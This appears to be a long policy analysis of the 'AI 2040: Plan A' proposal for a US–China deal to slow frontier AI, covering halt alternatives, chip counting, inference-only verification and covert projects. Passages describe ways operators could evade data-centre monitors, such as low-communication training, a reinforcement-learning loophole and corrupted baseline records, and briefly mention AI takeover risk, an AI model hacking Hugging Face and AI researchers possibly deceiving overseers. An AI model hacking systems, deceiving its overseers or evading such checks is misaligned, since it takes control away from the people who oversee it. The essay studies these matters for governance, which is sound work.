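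Lifland argues that it would. If the deal dissolves three years into Plan A, researchers will have spent those years using steadily better AI to work on alignment and to help governments make decisions. If it dissolves three years into Plan S, they will have had as much time but much less help from AI, and only older systems to study. Lessons from those systems may not carry over to AI capable of taking over. So for any given length of time, Lifland would rather keep raising AI's abilities as long as regulators can be highly confident that each step is safe.

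Plan A would accumulate danger as well as safety research, which weakens this argument. If the deal fails, the companies will have stronger AI than they had in 2029, many more chips, and access to one another's published methods. One critic complained that it leaves "lots of dry tinder around". Plan A proposes destroying the new data centres if the deal collapses, which would remove the chips but not the published algorithms or the stronger models. Lifland's comparison favours Plan A only if the benefit of the safety research gained in those years outweighs the danger of being closer to superintelligence.

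A contributor to *What's the plan for Plan A legislation?*, a discussion of how to turn the proposal into law, pointed out that China would also grow stronger during a halt that began in 2029. If the halt failed, the race that followed could be harder than one in which China mostly smuggles chips and copies Western models through distillation.

The two sides also disagree about which deal would last longer. Lifland guesses that a halt would break down sooner, because better AI would help countries develop technology that stabilises the agreement, though he admits that AI progress could be destabilising in other ways. Alexander thinks the biggest risk to Plan A is going too slowly and losing the deal as a result. thezvi, summarising the authors' case, adds that people need some benefit from continued progress to keep supporting the agreement. Critics reply that "no new training" is a line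 everyone can recognise, and that a deal could weaken once countries had crossed it. They point to human cloning, and to a lesser extent nuclear power, as technologies that the world has held back. Cloning is a weak precedent, because no country that gave it up feared falling behind a rival economically or militarily.

### How far AI can help with alignment

Whether better AI would help much with alignment research matters as much as how long a deal would last, because if it helped little, there would be little reason to build it before alignment was solved. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a decade of research by humans alone would probably not be enough to solve it, which suggests that a ten-year halt would be too short. He finds it plausible that a billion human-level AI researchers, thinking a hundred times faster than people, could solve it in a few years.

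Kokotajlo adds the condition that the AI researchers must themselves be aligned and must not deceive the people they work for. Establishing that is a large part of the problem they are supposed to help solve. In thezvi's collection of reactions, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favours a halt, predicts that people working with AI on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion is likely to be that nobody can safely reach superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people would be reluctant to hear it. Another critic argued that the tasks AI is good at, or will soon be good at, are not the ones that hold alignment research back.

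Soares nevertheless thinks that attempting Plan A would not be completely fatal, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S. Plan A allows for this, since its second pause has no fixed end. But by then the world would have top-expert-level AI, which critics who distrust the available safeguards think is already too dangerous.

Some supporters of a halt would instead use the time to try to improve research by making people more intelligent. One of them expects genetic selection or editing of embryos to work within the next couple of decades. The children would then have to grow up before they could do any research, so this approach needs a halt far longer than the authors expect any deal to last.

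Plan S has the clear advantage of simplicity. Its regulators apply one rule, that nobody trains new AI until there is very strong agreement that doing so is a good idea. Under Plan A, regulators must judge whether safety cases from dozens of companies are good enough, and keep doing so for many years, when a single bad approval could be disastrous. The AI Futures Project concedes that well-meaning but inexpert officials would be less likely to botch a halt. Lifland answers that any plan to resume progress will eventually need regulators who can make these judgements. That is true, but a halt would give governments years to train them.

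Some of the dispute is about what people want. One participant in the legislation discussion called handing over to AI in little more than a decade "indescribably abhorrent", and thought that recent political momentum pointed much more towards Plan S. Evidence about the reliability of treaties would not change that person's mind. Advocates of a halt acknowledge that it would give up useful AI and America's technological lead, and that verification could expose sensitive information.

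If the risk of the deal failing were very low, Lifland would consider the two plans close in value, with Plan S possibly better. He would still want to end the halt within about 30 to 100 years, because pandemics, nuclear war and covert AI projects would keep adding risk while it lasted. His preference for Plan A therefore depends heavily on a 35 to 40 percent estimate about a kind of treaty that has no precedent.

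### Limiting chips instead of algorithms

Plan S and Plan A both try to slow the discovery of better algorithms. Plan S bans the research, while Plan A allows it but steers companies towards improving AI with larger training runs. It does this because governments can switch off a data centre but cannot recall an algorithm once it has spread. Plan A therefore leads to an enormous build-up of chips, and several critics would do the reverse.

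A member of Lightcone, an organisation whose staff spent months working on the scenario, prefers a variant in which governments severely restrict the supply of chips but let work on algorithms continue. The shortage would slow that work too, and the member thinks it would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Inspectors can count factories and chips much more easily than they can judge ideas. Another critic showed why judging ideas is hard by imagining an Indian company that publishes a paper on making its AI smoother to use. Academics begin to suspect that the model has also become smarter, though the standard tests don't show it, and that the paper leaves out too much for anyone to reproduce the work. American regulators would have to decide whether the company had broken the rules, while handling similar complaints about many others.

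A more drastic proposal would dismantle the chip supply chain. China and America's allies would destroy a large share of existing AI chips, the factories that make them and the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits and come from a single Dutch company. They would also disperse the engineering teams so that knowledge of how to rebuild the industry faded. This answers the authors' main objection to a halt, because countries could not simply resume the race if the treaty later collapsed. A milder version would stop the production of lithography machines and gradually retire those in use, so that the stock of working chips shrank as old chips wore out.

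One of the plan's authors replied that dismantling the supply chain might be as good as Plan A or better, but saw a problem with hidden projects. A secret group with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage under Plan A because everyone else would have vastly more, but it could be a serious power in a world that had destroyed most of its chips. The author imagined such a project in 2040, using algorithms ten or even a hundred times more efficient than those of 2030. It would be a few years from automating AI research while governments still argued about how to restart that research in the open.

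Restricting chips works best if better algorithms depend on large experiments. A defender of Plan A estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress does, in which case a chip shortage would slow that progress too. Some critics expect researchers to find a method so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. If they are right, chip limits would fail under any of these plans, and Plan A's total research transparency would make the method public. These critics want penalties for sharing such research instead.

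## Getting the United States and China to agree

In the scenario, Congress passes an AI Transparency Act and some other modest reforms in 2027, and the companies keep racing. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that even if current growth slowed, AI firms could be the largest companies in the world by 2028 and spend more on data centres than the United States spends on its armed forces. AI therefore dominates that year's presidential election. The candidates argue over whether to race China through an intelligence explosion or to negotiate, and Plan A does not name the winner.

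In Astral Codex Ten's account, repeated shocks from new AI models convince the American government that it is losing control of events. Its analysts still insist that if America slows down alone, China will continue and gain a dangerous advantage. In 2029 the new president offers China a joint system of regulation, and China accepts. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the deal then extends to every country that has a major AI programme or a part in the chip supply, but there is no single global regulator.

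Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may regret that nothing important happens in the story before the treaty. He thinks China would be more likely to sign if America had already put a good version of the rules into its own law. He also thinks such a law might be easier to pass than a treaty, because many Americans want regulation whatever China does. China hawks in Washington argue that America should accept no limits until China is bound by the same ones. Passing a domestic law first seems more practical, since it would show that Washington can restrain its own companies. It would also weaken America's bargaining position a little, because China would already have part of what it wanted.

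### What each party gets

Under the deal proposed in AI 2040, the United States would hold 35 percent of the compute and robots, China 20 percent and the rest of the world 45 percent. This would be a steep drop for the United States, where almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were located in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

America would still have far more chips than before. At the low end of Kokotajlo's estimate, the world's compute would grow tenfold under the deal, and a 35 percent share would then be between four and five times what America had when it held 75 percent.

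The split includes robots because unequal economic growth could start another arms race. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would be nine times what it was at the start, and the United States could easily crush China.

China would also get access to American research methods, since companies in every member country would have to publish their methods. Both governments would raise the permitted level of AI ability at the same time and by the same amount. Other countries would get data centres on their territory, use of the AI systems and a share of the wealth.

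Alexander calls including these countries "a nice gesture" that the plan does not strictly need, because none of them could do much with AI alone. That understates their importance, since the most advanced chip factories are in Taiwan and a Dutch company makes the machines those factories depend on. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a better reason for the 45 percent. He said that several AI companies in one country are "a monopoly waiting to happen", because the government could nationalise them all in a day.

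The split settles who owns the compute but not who decides how to use it. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan is only half a deal because it details how to make compute visible to governments but gives no procedure for deciding what they will allow. This is a real gap. If Washington judged a new training run safe and Beijing did not, the treaty would need a rule for resolving the disagreement. Giving each side a veto would let either government block everyone's progress to win concessions on trade or territory.

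### Why China might accept

Alexander argues that China's leaders have reason to agree because they share some American worries, including the speed of change and the possibility of an existential disaster. He says they are also losing the race, so an "enforced tie" would improve their position. Kokotajlo also expects China and Russia to worry that a country with superintelligence could undermine their governments, assassinate their leaders or stir up revolutions. Each side would inspect the other, so the deal would not require China to trust America.

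There is good evidence that China is behind the United States in AI. The researcher Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by several months or more. In August, Kokotajlo put the gap at about six months.

It is less clear that China's leaders think they are losing a race to superintelligence. In the same testimony, Chan said that they aim to use AI as a general-purpose technology in manufacturing, health care, education and government, rather than to build human-level general AI. A government with that goal would lose little by being six months behind, and would have no obvious reason to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres.

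The plan's FAQ suggests that the Chinese Communist Party will change its view once the stakes are clear. The blogger Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, calls this an "awakening" theory of politics. He argues that Chinese leaders could fully understand the risks and still prefer a weaker AI industry of their own to an international consortium, which might give them better AI but would expose sensitive research, constrain the military and loosen the Party's control.

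Friedman is right that better information might not change Beijing's mind. But a weaker, independent AI industry is a safe choice for China only if the United States does not get superintelligence first. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, China could not stay independent for long after the United States had superintelligence. Beijing's answer would therefore depend largely on whether it believed the forecast.

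China might also dispute the terms. The deal would make the two countries equal in research methods and in the AI they may build, but China would have only four-sevenths as much compute as America. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) argues that China will reject any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They want America to use "the threat of throttling" as leverage, presumably by restricting China's access to chips. A proposal from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, is more generous to China than Plan A. It would create a joint US–China laboratory and split inference compute roughly equally. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask for more than the 20 percent of compute they would get under Plan A.

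### Whether America would give up its lead

Friedman's main objection is that the same terms that attract Beijing would put off Washington. Inspection can assure each side that the other is keeping the deal, Friedman argues, but it cannot make a side accept a division of benefits it finds unacceptable. Forethought, a research organisation, received similar comments on its essay about the plan. One reader agreed that Plan A would strengthen China, and wanted research into a treaty that would preserve the current balance of power.

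AI 2040 argues that America's lead is worth little, because it is short and because whoever wins the race will probably lose control of the AI. A rough calculation shows how much the risk of losing control matters. Suppose each government values sole control of superintelligence at 100, its share under the deal at the percentage it receives, and losing the race or losing control to AI at zero. Lifland gives a 25 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover in a race and a 72 percent chance under Plan A. America's 35 percent share is then worth 0.72 × 35, or about 25, and China's 20 percent share is worth 0.72 × 20, or about 14. The value of racing depends on who would win.

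| Who would win a race | Race, for America | Deal, for America | Race, for China | Deal, for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly America | 25 | 25 | 0 | 14 |
| Even odds | 12.5 | 25 | 12.5 | 14 |
| Certainly China | 0 | 25 | 25 | 14 |

If America is sure to win, it gains nothing by signing, while China gains a great deal. If the two are evenly matched, both do better with the deal, though China does only slightly better. If China is sure to win, it would refuse to sign unless it received about 35 percent.

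LawAI reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the contest to a footrace with a huge prize for the winner and a punishment for the loser. A runner who is far ahead should keep running, but two runners at the starting line would do best to cancel the race. By this reasoning, America's lead makes a treaty harder to reach, and Chinese progress would make one easier until China expected to win.

The calculation is crude because it treats a third of the world's compute as only a third as good as ruling the world. Most presidents would presumably prefer a safe third to a gamble on everything, so the calculation undervalues the deal. The result is even more sensitive to the danger of racing. Kokotajlo gives a race only a 10 percent chance of avoiding takeover, which makes the deal worth more than twice as much as the race even for a country certain to win. Greenblatt's estimate of 55 percent makes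 the race worth about twice as much as the deal for that country. Good inspection alone would not persuade an American president who shared Greenblatt's view of the race and cared mainly about American power.

This gives some support to Richard Ngo's complaint that the authors reinforce a harmful story by writing so much about a race with China. Ngo would rather deny that anyone can win such a race. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo may be right, but that the team wanted to start from how policymakers in Washington already think.

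The authors also expect the leading AI companies to resist. Under the treaty, America would give up its lead in exchange for safety and a large share of the compute, but its top companies would have to publish the methods that keep them ahead, which would let dozens of competitors catch up. Kokotajlo said that until recently the companies' stated intention was more or less to race.

The AI companies' position softened after the plan came out in July. About a thousand employees of AI companies signed a petition saying that the government should be able to slow AI development and coordinate this with other countries. According to Kokotajlo, OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it. Goldstein and Salib note that in September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for a slower pace. But the companies would probably fight hardest over transparency, because they could keep their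 commercial positions under a slowdown that applied equally to their rivals, but not if they had to publish their research.

### What the two governments did in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, and AI came up at each meeting. After the first, in Beijing in May, China announced that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the think tank CSIS, reported that the American government had made no similar announcement. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising".

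The second summit took place over three days in Washington in late September. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the governments agreed to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents, hold talks on AI in November and improve crisis communication between their armed forces. It said the summit produced no major breakthroughs. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

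Trump and Xi were far apart on AI regulation. Mills (2026) reported in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that Xi wanted AI to remain "under human control", while Trump intended to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". Trump's trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments" from the meeting.

They met again on November 19 in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest, but not its definition. The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military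 decisions that use AI.

In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The United States had tightened restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China shortly before the meeting. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described a brief hug and hand-holding but reported no settlement of the dispute over chips and export controls.

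This record is mildly encouraging for Plan A. The two countries' leaders now discuss superintelligence with each other, which suggests that Beijing is aware of the problem. An incident channel would also give officials some practice in sharing unwelcome news about AI. But none of these agreements limits training, requires chips to be counted or allows inspectors into data centres, which are the main terms of the treaty in the scenario.

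The year's diplomacy also undercuts the common American argument that China would never cooperate, since in public China asked for coordination and America turned down global rules. Xi's statements are still weak evidence that China would accept Plan A. A country that is behind has an interest in restraining the one ahead, and Xi called for human control of AI, which is compatible with building it as fast as possible. China's top diplomat has said that Beijing is speeding up work on a global AI cooperation organisation, according to Semafor, but such an organisation would demand much less of China than foreign inspections would.

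### Whether the story is too unlikely

Semafor's columnist wrote that the plan "reads a bit like a fairy tale" in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics, self-interest and greed. A reader of Forethought's essay thought anyone who gave such an arrangement even a remote chance was ignorant of the long history of failed international coordination.

Plan A needs many things to go right, which is a fair reason to doubt it will happen. AI has to dominate an election, the winner has to favour a treaty, China has to accept, the inspections have to satisfy both sides and most other countries have to join. If each of these five steps had a 60 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about 8 percent. The authors give Plan A similar odds, 3 to 15 percent. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the team aimed for careful analysis rather than persuasion, and that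 he hoped "more savvy people" would turn it into something more compelling.

Past arms treaties give the plan more support than the Forethought reader allowed. Alexander points out that the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted for decades before Russia's war in Ukraine strained them and the last one expired in 2026. He also notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Rivals can evidently make arms agreements with inspections, though those treaties limited weapons that both sides already understood and did not require either to share its best technology.

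The treaty would also depend heavily on two leaders. One reader, recalling the saying that only Nixon could have opened relations with China, thought that only a right-wing president with firm support could make this deal. *Plan A* avoids that problem by not saying who wins in 2028. Even a president who could sign the treaty would not stay in office long enough to keep it, since Americans would elect a president in 2032 and again in 2036, before the limits begin to loosen. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, similarly said of the September summit that personal diplomacy matters, but that regular contact between officials and armed forces could make stability more durable. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported after Shenzhen that analysts already saw changing politics in Washington and the new chip restrictions as threats to the truce.

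Taiwan may be the hardest problem, and it gets too little attention in the case for China's consent. Alexander says that controlling the supply of new chips would be easy because the factories are in America, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". The most important factories belong to TSMC in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. The treaty could not work without Chinese inspectors inside those factories. Taiwan's government might see them as a threat, and Beijing might treat letting them in as a step towards recognising its claim. Kokotajlo said a conflict over Taiwan could break the deal after a few years, and the plan includes measures to limit the damage if the deal breaks down. Those measures would not help negotiators agree on Taiwan's part in the treaty.

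Kokotajlo has nevertheless become slightly more hopeful. When Lawfare interviewed him on August 3, the host, Kevin Frazier, said that Kokotajlo had raised his estimate for Plan A from 15 to 18 percent and lowered his estimate for the race from 30 to 20 percent. Frazier attributed the change to an OpenAI model's hack of Hugging Face. Kokotajlo put more stress on the employees' petition and the companies' response to it, which he summarised as "How about not plan D?" His estimate for Plan A rose by much less than his estimate for the race fell, because the news had persuaded him that governments and companies were more likely to do something about the race, but only a little more likely to sign a treaty with China.

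## Counting the world's AI chips and pausing training

In the scenario, once the two governments sign, inspectors first spend 2029 locating the world's AI chips and checking that nobody is using them to train new models. AI 2040 says the governments carry out the plan "imperfectly and only in the nick of time", and the count leaves about 1 percent of the world's compute unaccounted for.

### Why the deal starts with chips

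AI chips are easy to count partly because few companies make them. Astral Codex Ten names Nvidia in America and Huawei in China among the designers, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in America and SMIC in China among the manufacturers. Ownership is also concentrated. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists this among the reasons compute suits verification, and adds that outsiders can measure compute, for example in operations per second.

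Large collections of chips are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes. At nearly 700 watts per H100-equivalent, a site with a million of them would need roughly the output of a large power station.

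The rules would not cover phones and laptops. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that one H100 costs about $40,000, so a cheaper device cannot contain one. Linking many ordinary chips together is very inefficient because their connections are slow and their memories are small. The largest decentralised training run so far reached about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model. Alexander accepts that these limits will not protect against dangerous training forever. Better chips and algorithms may one day let people train dangerous AI on a university's hardware, and inspectors could not find every possible site.

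### How the count works

*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) surveys verification methods by dividing them into unilateral and bilateral ones. A country can use unilateral methods, such as studying satellite images, without its rival's consent, but it needs that consent for bilateral methods, such as walking through a data centre. Plan A's chip count uses both kinds.

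The count begins with owners declaring how many chips they have and where, and suppliers declaring what they sold and to whom. Inspectors then compare the lists. If a supplier reports selling 10,000 chips to a company that declares 8,000, the company has to explain what happened to the other 2,000. To hide those chips without creating a mismatch, the buyer and the supplier would have to report the same false number, and the supplier's figures would still have to match the factory's.

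Outsiders already make rough counts of AI chips. Epoch AI (2026) estimates who owns Nvidia's chips from the company's disclosures, analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. The method is less informative about China, where a treaty would need it most. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers as a group, so its estimates don't show which company has them or where they are. Sales records also may not show where chips end up when buyers resell or smuggle them.

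Satellite images help inspectors find large undeclared sites but are much less useful for finding small ones. At 700 watts each, 2,800 H100-equivalents would draw about 2 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use.

In the scenario, governments offer amnesty and cash to owners who come forward after the deadline. Without the offer, a company that bought smuggled chips would have good reason to keep quiet, since a thousand H100s are worth about $40 million at today's price. Money is unlikely to tempt a government that is hiding chips, so the offer mainly resolves the commercial cases and leaves inspectors with fewer gaps to investigate.

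Inspectors from each country then visit the other's sites. In Alexander's account, the two governments move almost all the chips they have found into licensed data centres, which he calls "whitesites". Auditors from the other side can check that the monitoring equipment there is in place and that nobody has tampered with it.

Friedman objects that the story makes the American half of this too easy. Private companies own the data centres, Congress controls spending, and courts rule on property and constitutional claims. An American president could not simply order a company to admit Chinese inspectors, and Congress would probably have to approve the money for late declarers. Lawsuits alone could take up much of a year when everything has to happen quickly.

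The last step is to control new chips at the factory. Auditors from both countries check that factories send chips only to licensed customers. Alexander notes that something like this already exists, so the deal would tighten current restrictions and let both countries take part in the auditing. Factory control also reduces the share of compute that the count missed. If 1 percent of the world's compute is missing and the total then doubles, with every new chip going to a monitored site, the missing share falls to half a percent even if inspectors find nothing more.

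Chips could also help report their location. A chip exchanges signals with servers at known places, and the response times show roughly how far away it is. This fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret key, because another machine could then answer in its place. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reported on Nvidia's plan to check the location of chips at non-American firms that rent out computing power, though Nvidia had given no start date. The research centre CSET put the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which could confirm that a chip is in the right region but not the right building.

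### How many chips would be missing

AI 2040 equates 0.001 percent of the world's compute with about 2,800 H100-equivalents, which implies a world total of about 280 million. One of the authors has put the total at about 200 million at the start of 2029, so 280 million would fit a date later that year.

| Share of world compute in the scenario | H100-equivalents | Compared with the whole world in January 2026 (15 million) |
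|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 2,800 | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 280,000 | 2% |
| 1% | 2.8 million | 19% |
| 1.5% | 4.2 million | 28% |
| 100% | 280 million | 19 times as much |

The missing 1 percent would be nearly a fifth of all AI compute at the start of 2026. At a single site, it would need almost 2 gigawatts and would be easy to find. Owners could instead spread it over a thousand sites of 2,800 H100-equivalents each, but they would have to keep every site secret, and the chips would be hard to use together. AI 2040: Plan A estimates that a hidden project with 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

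The main text of AI 2040 puts the unmonitored share of existing chips at about 1 percent, while Alexander's introduction puts it at 1.5 percent. Alexander took his figure from the supplement on covert projects, where the authors estimate that governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. The story depicts a single outcome, and its figure is probably a rounder version of the same estimate. The difference is 1.4 million H100-equivalents, which is a lot of hardware but well within the authors' uncertainty. Their 80 percent range for the unmonitored share goes as low as 0.1 percent.

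### What stops in 2029, and what doesn't

The plan would bar companies from training new models during the pause. They also could not fine-tune old ones on monitored chips, because those chips would run only approved model weights. Inference would continue, so existing chatbots would remain available and companies could build new products around them. Researchers could study existing models and work on theory, but could not run experiments that require training.

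Plan A delays superintelligence until 2040, but its first pause lasts only about a year and stops AI training, not all AI research. Training restarts in January 2030, and companies build steadily stronger models until a second pause in 2035. Semafor described the proposal as "a temporary pause of frontier AI research", which is right about its being temporary but suggests that more than training stops.

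The first pause ends when governments reach an agreement. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, they negotiate at length before companies resume training under total research transparency. The date training resumes depends on diplomacy rather than on solving alignment, so a country content with the pause could prolong it by dragging out the talks.

### How a data centre could show that it isn't training

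Inference-only verification checks that monitored chips run only permitted models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, contrasts it with training verification, which checks that a training run keeps to agreed limits, such as a maximum amount of compute. Training verification is arguably harder, so Plan A begins with inference only and adds verified training later. Lui warns against putting nearly all the technical and political effort into inference-only verification, because training verification is what would allow some training to continue. Plan A also needs training verification to restart training in 2030.

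Plan A's first measure is to restrict the connections between racks, the cabinets that hold the chips. Racks exchange far more data during training than when they serve customers. The plan would physically remove the network that racks use for training, and inspectors could cap traffic on the remaining one at, say, 10 megabytes a second for each rack. A full update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would then take 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 100,000 seconds to send, or about 28 hours. In ordinary training, racks may exchange such updates every ten seconds or so.

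A cheat would turn to training methods that communicate less. The training run for a model called Covenant-72B compressed each update 146-fold and sent one only every 30 steps. If that worked for a trillion-parameter model, each rack would compute for five minutes and then spend about 45 minutes sending the result, which would make training roughly ten times slower. Tenfold isn't enough, because if 1 percent of the world's chips are hidden, inspectors need to slow training on the other 99 percent about a hundredfold to make them no more useful to a cheat than the hidden ones. The real slowdown could be much larger than tenfold, because Covenant-72B is far smaller than a frontier model and was trained on only 20 groups of machines, while a frontier data centre would need thousands.

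Regularly wiping the racks' memory would make such cheating harder. If inspectors erase a rack and reload only approved weights each time, the rack cannot build up the results of a long training run. In a first test by the engineering firm Amodo Design, a provable wipe took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched. A Plan A co-author suggested keeping the storage drives outside the racks, which might cut the time to about 43 minutes.

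Inspectors could also record the traffic in and out of each rack and recompute a random sample of it on a separate machine, using the approved model and software. If the results don't match, the rack was doing something else. A small sample is enough. If the inspectors recompute one in every thousand computations, someone who runs 1,000 forbidden ones has a 37 percent chance of going undetected (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and someone who runs 5,000 has less than a 1 percent chance. Training a large model in pieces that small would take far more than 5,000 of them.

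Replay requires trust that the inspectors' machine won't leak secrets, because it has to see the model and some customers' conversations. Engineers might be able to limit the machine's covert outgoing traffic to about a kilobit a second. At that rate, stealing a trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years, but a valuable algorithm or a customer's private message may fit on a page and could still leak quickly. Total research transparency would eventually make most of the algorithms public anyway, but not yet in 2029, when the pause begins.

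Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, would avoid this problem by letting a company prove that it ran an approved model without revealing the model's weights. In one small experiment, producing such a proof took over a million times longer than the computation itself. Sampling reduces the computing needed here too, but each proof has to cover all the text the model had read up to that point, which could increase it another ten-thousandfold for long conversations.

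Reinforcement learning, which companies now use to train models, creates a loophole. A model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the company adjusts the weights. Generating the attempts is inference, so a cheat could do it on monitored chips, adjust the weights at a small hidden site and try to send the new weights back. Inspectors could limit the data entering the monitored chips as well as the data leaving them, but a model that watches video or operates a computer needs a lot of incoming data.

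### How ready the tools are

Inspectors could already collect declarations, compare sales records, study satellite images and visit sites. But they could not yet be confident that a running data centre was doing only inference. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, concluded on December 1 that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Governments could turn them back on once they had better verification tools.

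Research on verifying international AI agreements looked promising in 2025. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, set out workable methods and argued that early investment would reduce cost and security worries. Harack was less hopeful about mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. That matters little for a pause, because training a frontier model requires thousands of chips running for months, and the methods under study are meant for operations of that size.

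The best new experimental result is from November. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clipped a sensor around the power supply of an AI chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, training or doing inference. Monitoring software learned the pattern of permitted work and flagged anything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training, even when Kimpson used five tricks to disguise it. When training alternated with permitted inference, the software caught all 188 episodes, half of them within three seconds.

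The same monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That rate is low for one chip, but it would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour in a data centre with 100,000 monitored chips. Inspectors would therefore have to look for alarms on many chips at once, which large training runs should cause. Nobody has shown that this method works across a whole data centre when the owner is trying to defeat it.

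Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready, and has recommended grants to organisations building it. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Kokotajlo's advice, list devices that engineers still need to develop and test, including kits for converting existing data centres to inference only. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* says that research groups have begun building components and pilot systems.

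The estimate of one or two years looks plausible for sensors, traffic recorders and basic replay, but optimistic for a complete system that two hostile governments would trust. Engineers don't know how well low-communication training works at frontier scale, how fast they can wipe a rack, or how little information a replay machine can leak. They also have no agreed way to tell training from inference without reading a company's code. One proposal would require a company to show that it can reproduce any output from a fixed model, a small input and a limited amount of compute. Its supporters calculate that a large training run would exceed those limits about a millionfold, but the proposal is new and few people have tried to break it.

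The field is also small. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, described "a small group of engineers". About 40 people attended what *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* calls the first AI treaty verification workshop of its kind. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) records more than 100 people at a broader event in May. More money could probably speed up the work a good deal, though each side would still need time to examine the equipment before trusting it.

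### If the checks fail or come late

Some failures would be obvious because suppliers' and buyers' figures would not match, a replayed computation would give a different answer, or an undeclared building would turn out to need a lot of power. Kimpson found that a monitor's failure is also obvious when its record of permitted work is incomplete. When the record had no examples of an idle chip, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the time that the chip was idle.

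A corrupt record is more dangerous. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording what is supposed to be permitted work, the monitor learns to treat training as normal. Kimpson found that it could then miss hidden training and raise no alarm during honest work, so inspectors would see no sign of a problem. They would need to make the first recording themselves, on chips they controlled, and add a different kind of check.

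The more likely problem is that the verification equipment won't be ready in time. For a president taking office in January 2029 to have it in place that year, developers would need to start serious work by 2027 to leave time to manufacture and install it. If the equipment wasn't ready, the governments could still pause training by switching chips off. But that would also stop the AI services people and businesses rely on, making the pause much harder to sustain.

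Lifland (2026), a Plan A co-author, proposes a less drastic substitute in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Companies would regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and customers, and outside auditors would check the reports. Lifland considers such reports necessary for almost any slowdown short of shutting off the chips.

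Dean and Larsen concede in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that the basic version is not robust enough, because a slowdown would give companies a strong motive to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. That may be good enough for their example, in which a company cuts the share of compute it uses for research on making AI more capable from 66 percent to 20. But it would be a poor substitute for the devices in a complete pause, because 6 percent of the scenario's 280 million H100-equivalents is about 17 million, six times as much as the inspectors fail to find.

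## How far a hidden project could get

Chips that inspectors fail to find limit how long Plan A can take. A secret project using them could ignore the deal's limits, and if it reached superintelligence first, its owner could overpower the countries that complied. The deal therefore has to achieve its aims, above all solving alignment, before such a project could succeed. In Alexander's worst case on Astral Codex Ten, China uses a hidden 1.5 percent of its compute to train a military AI. AI 2040: Plan A estimates that a hidden project would need a decade or more to reach superintelligence, so a deal that runs from 2029 to 2040 has barely enough time.

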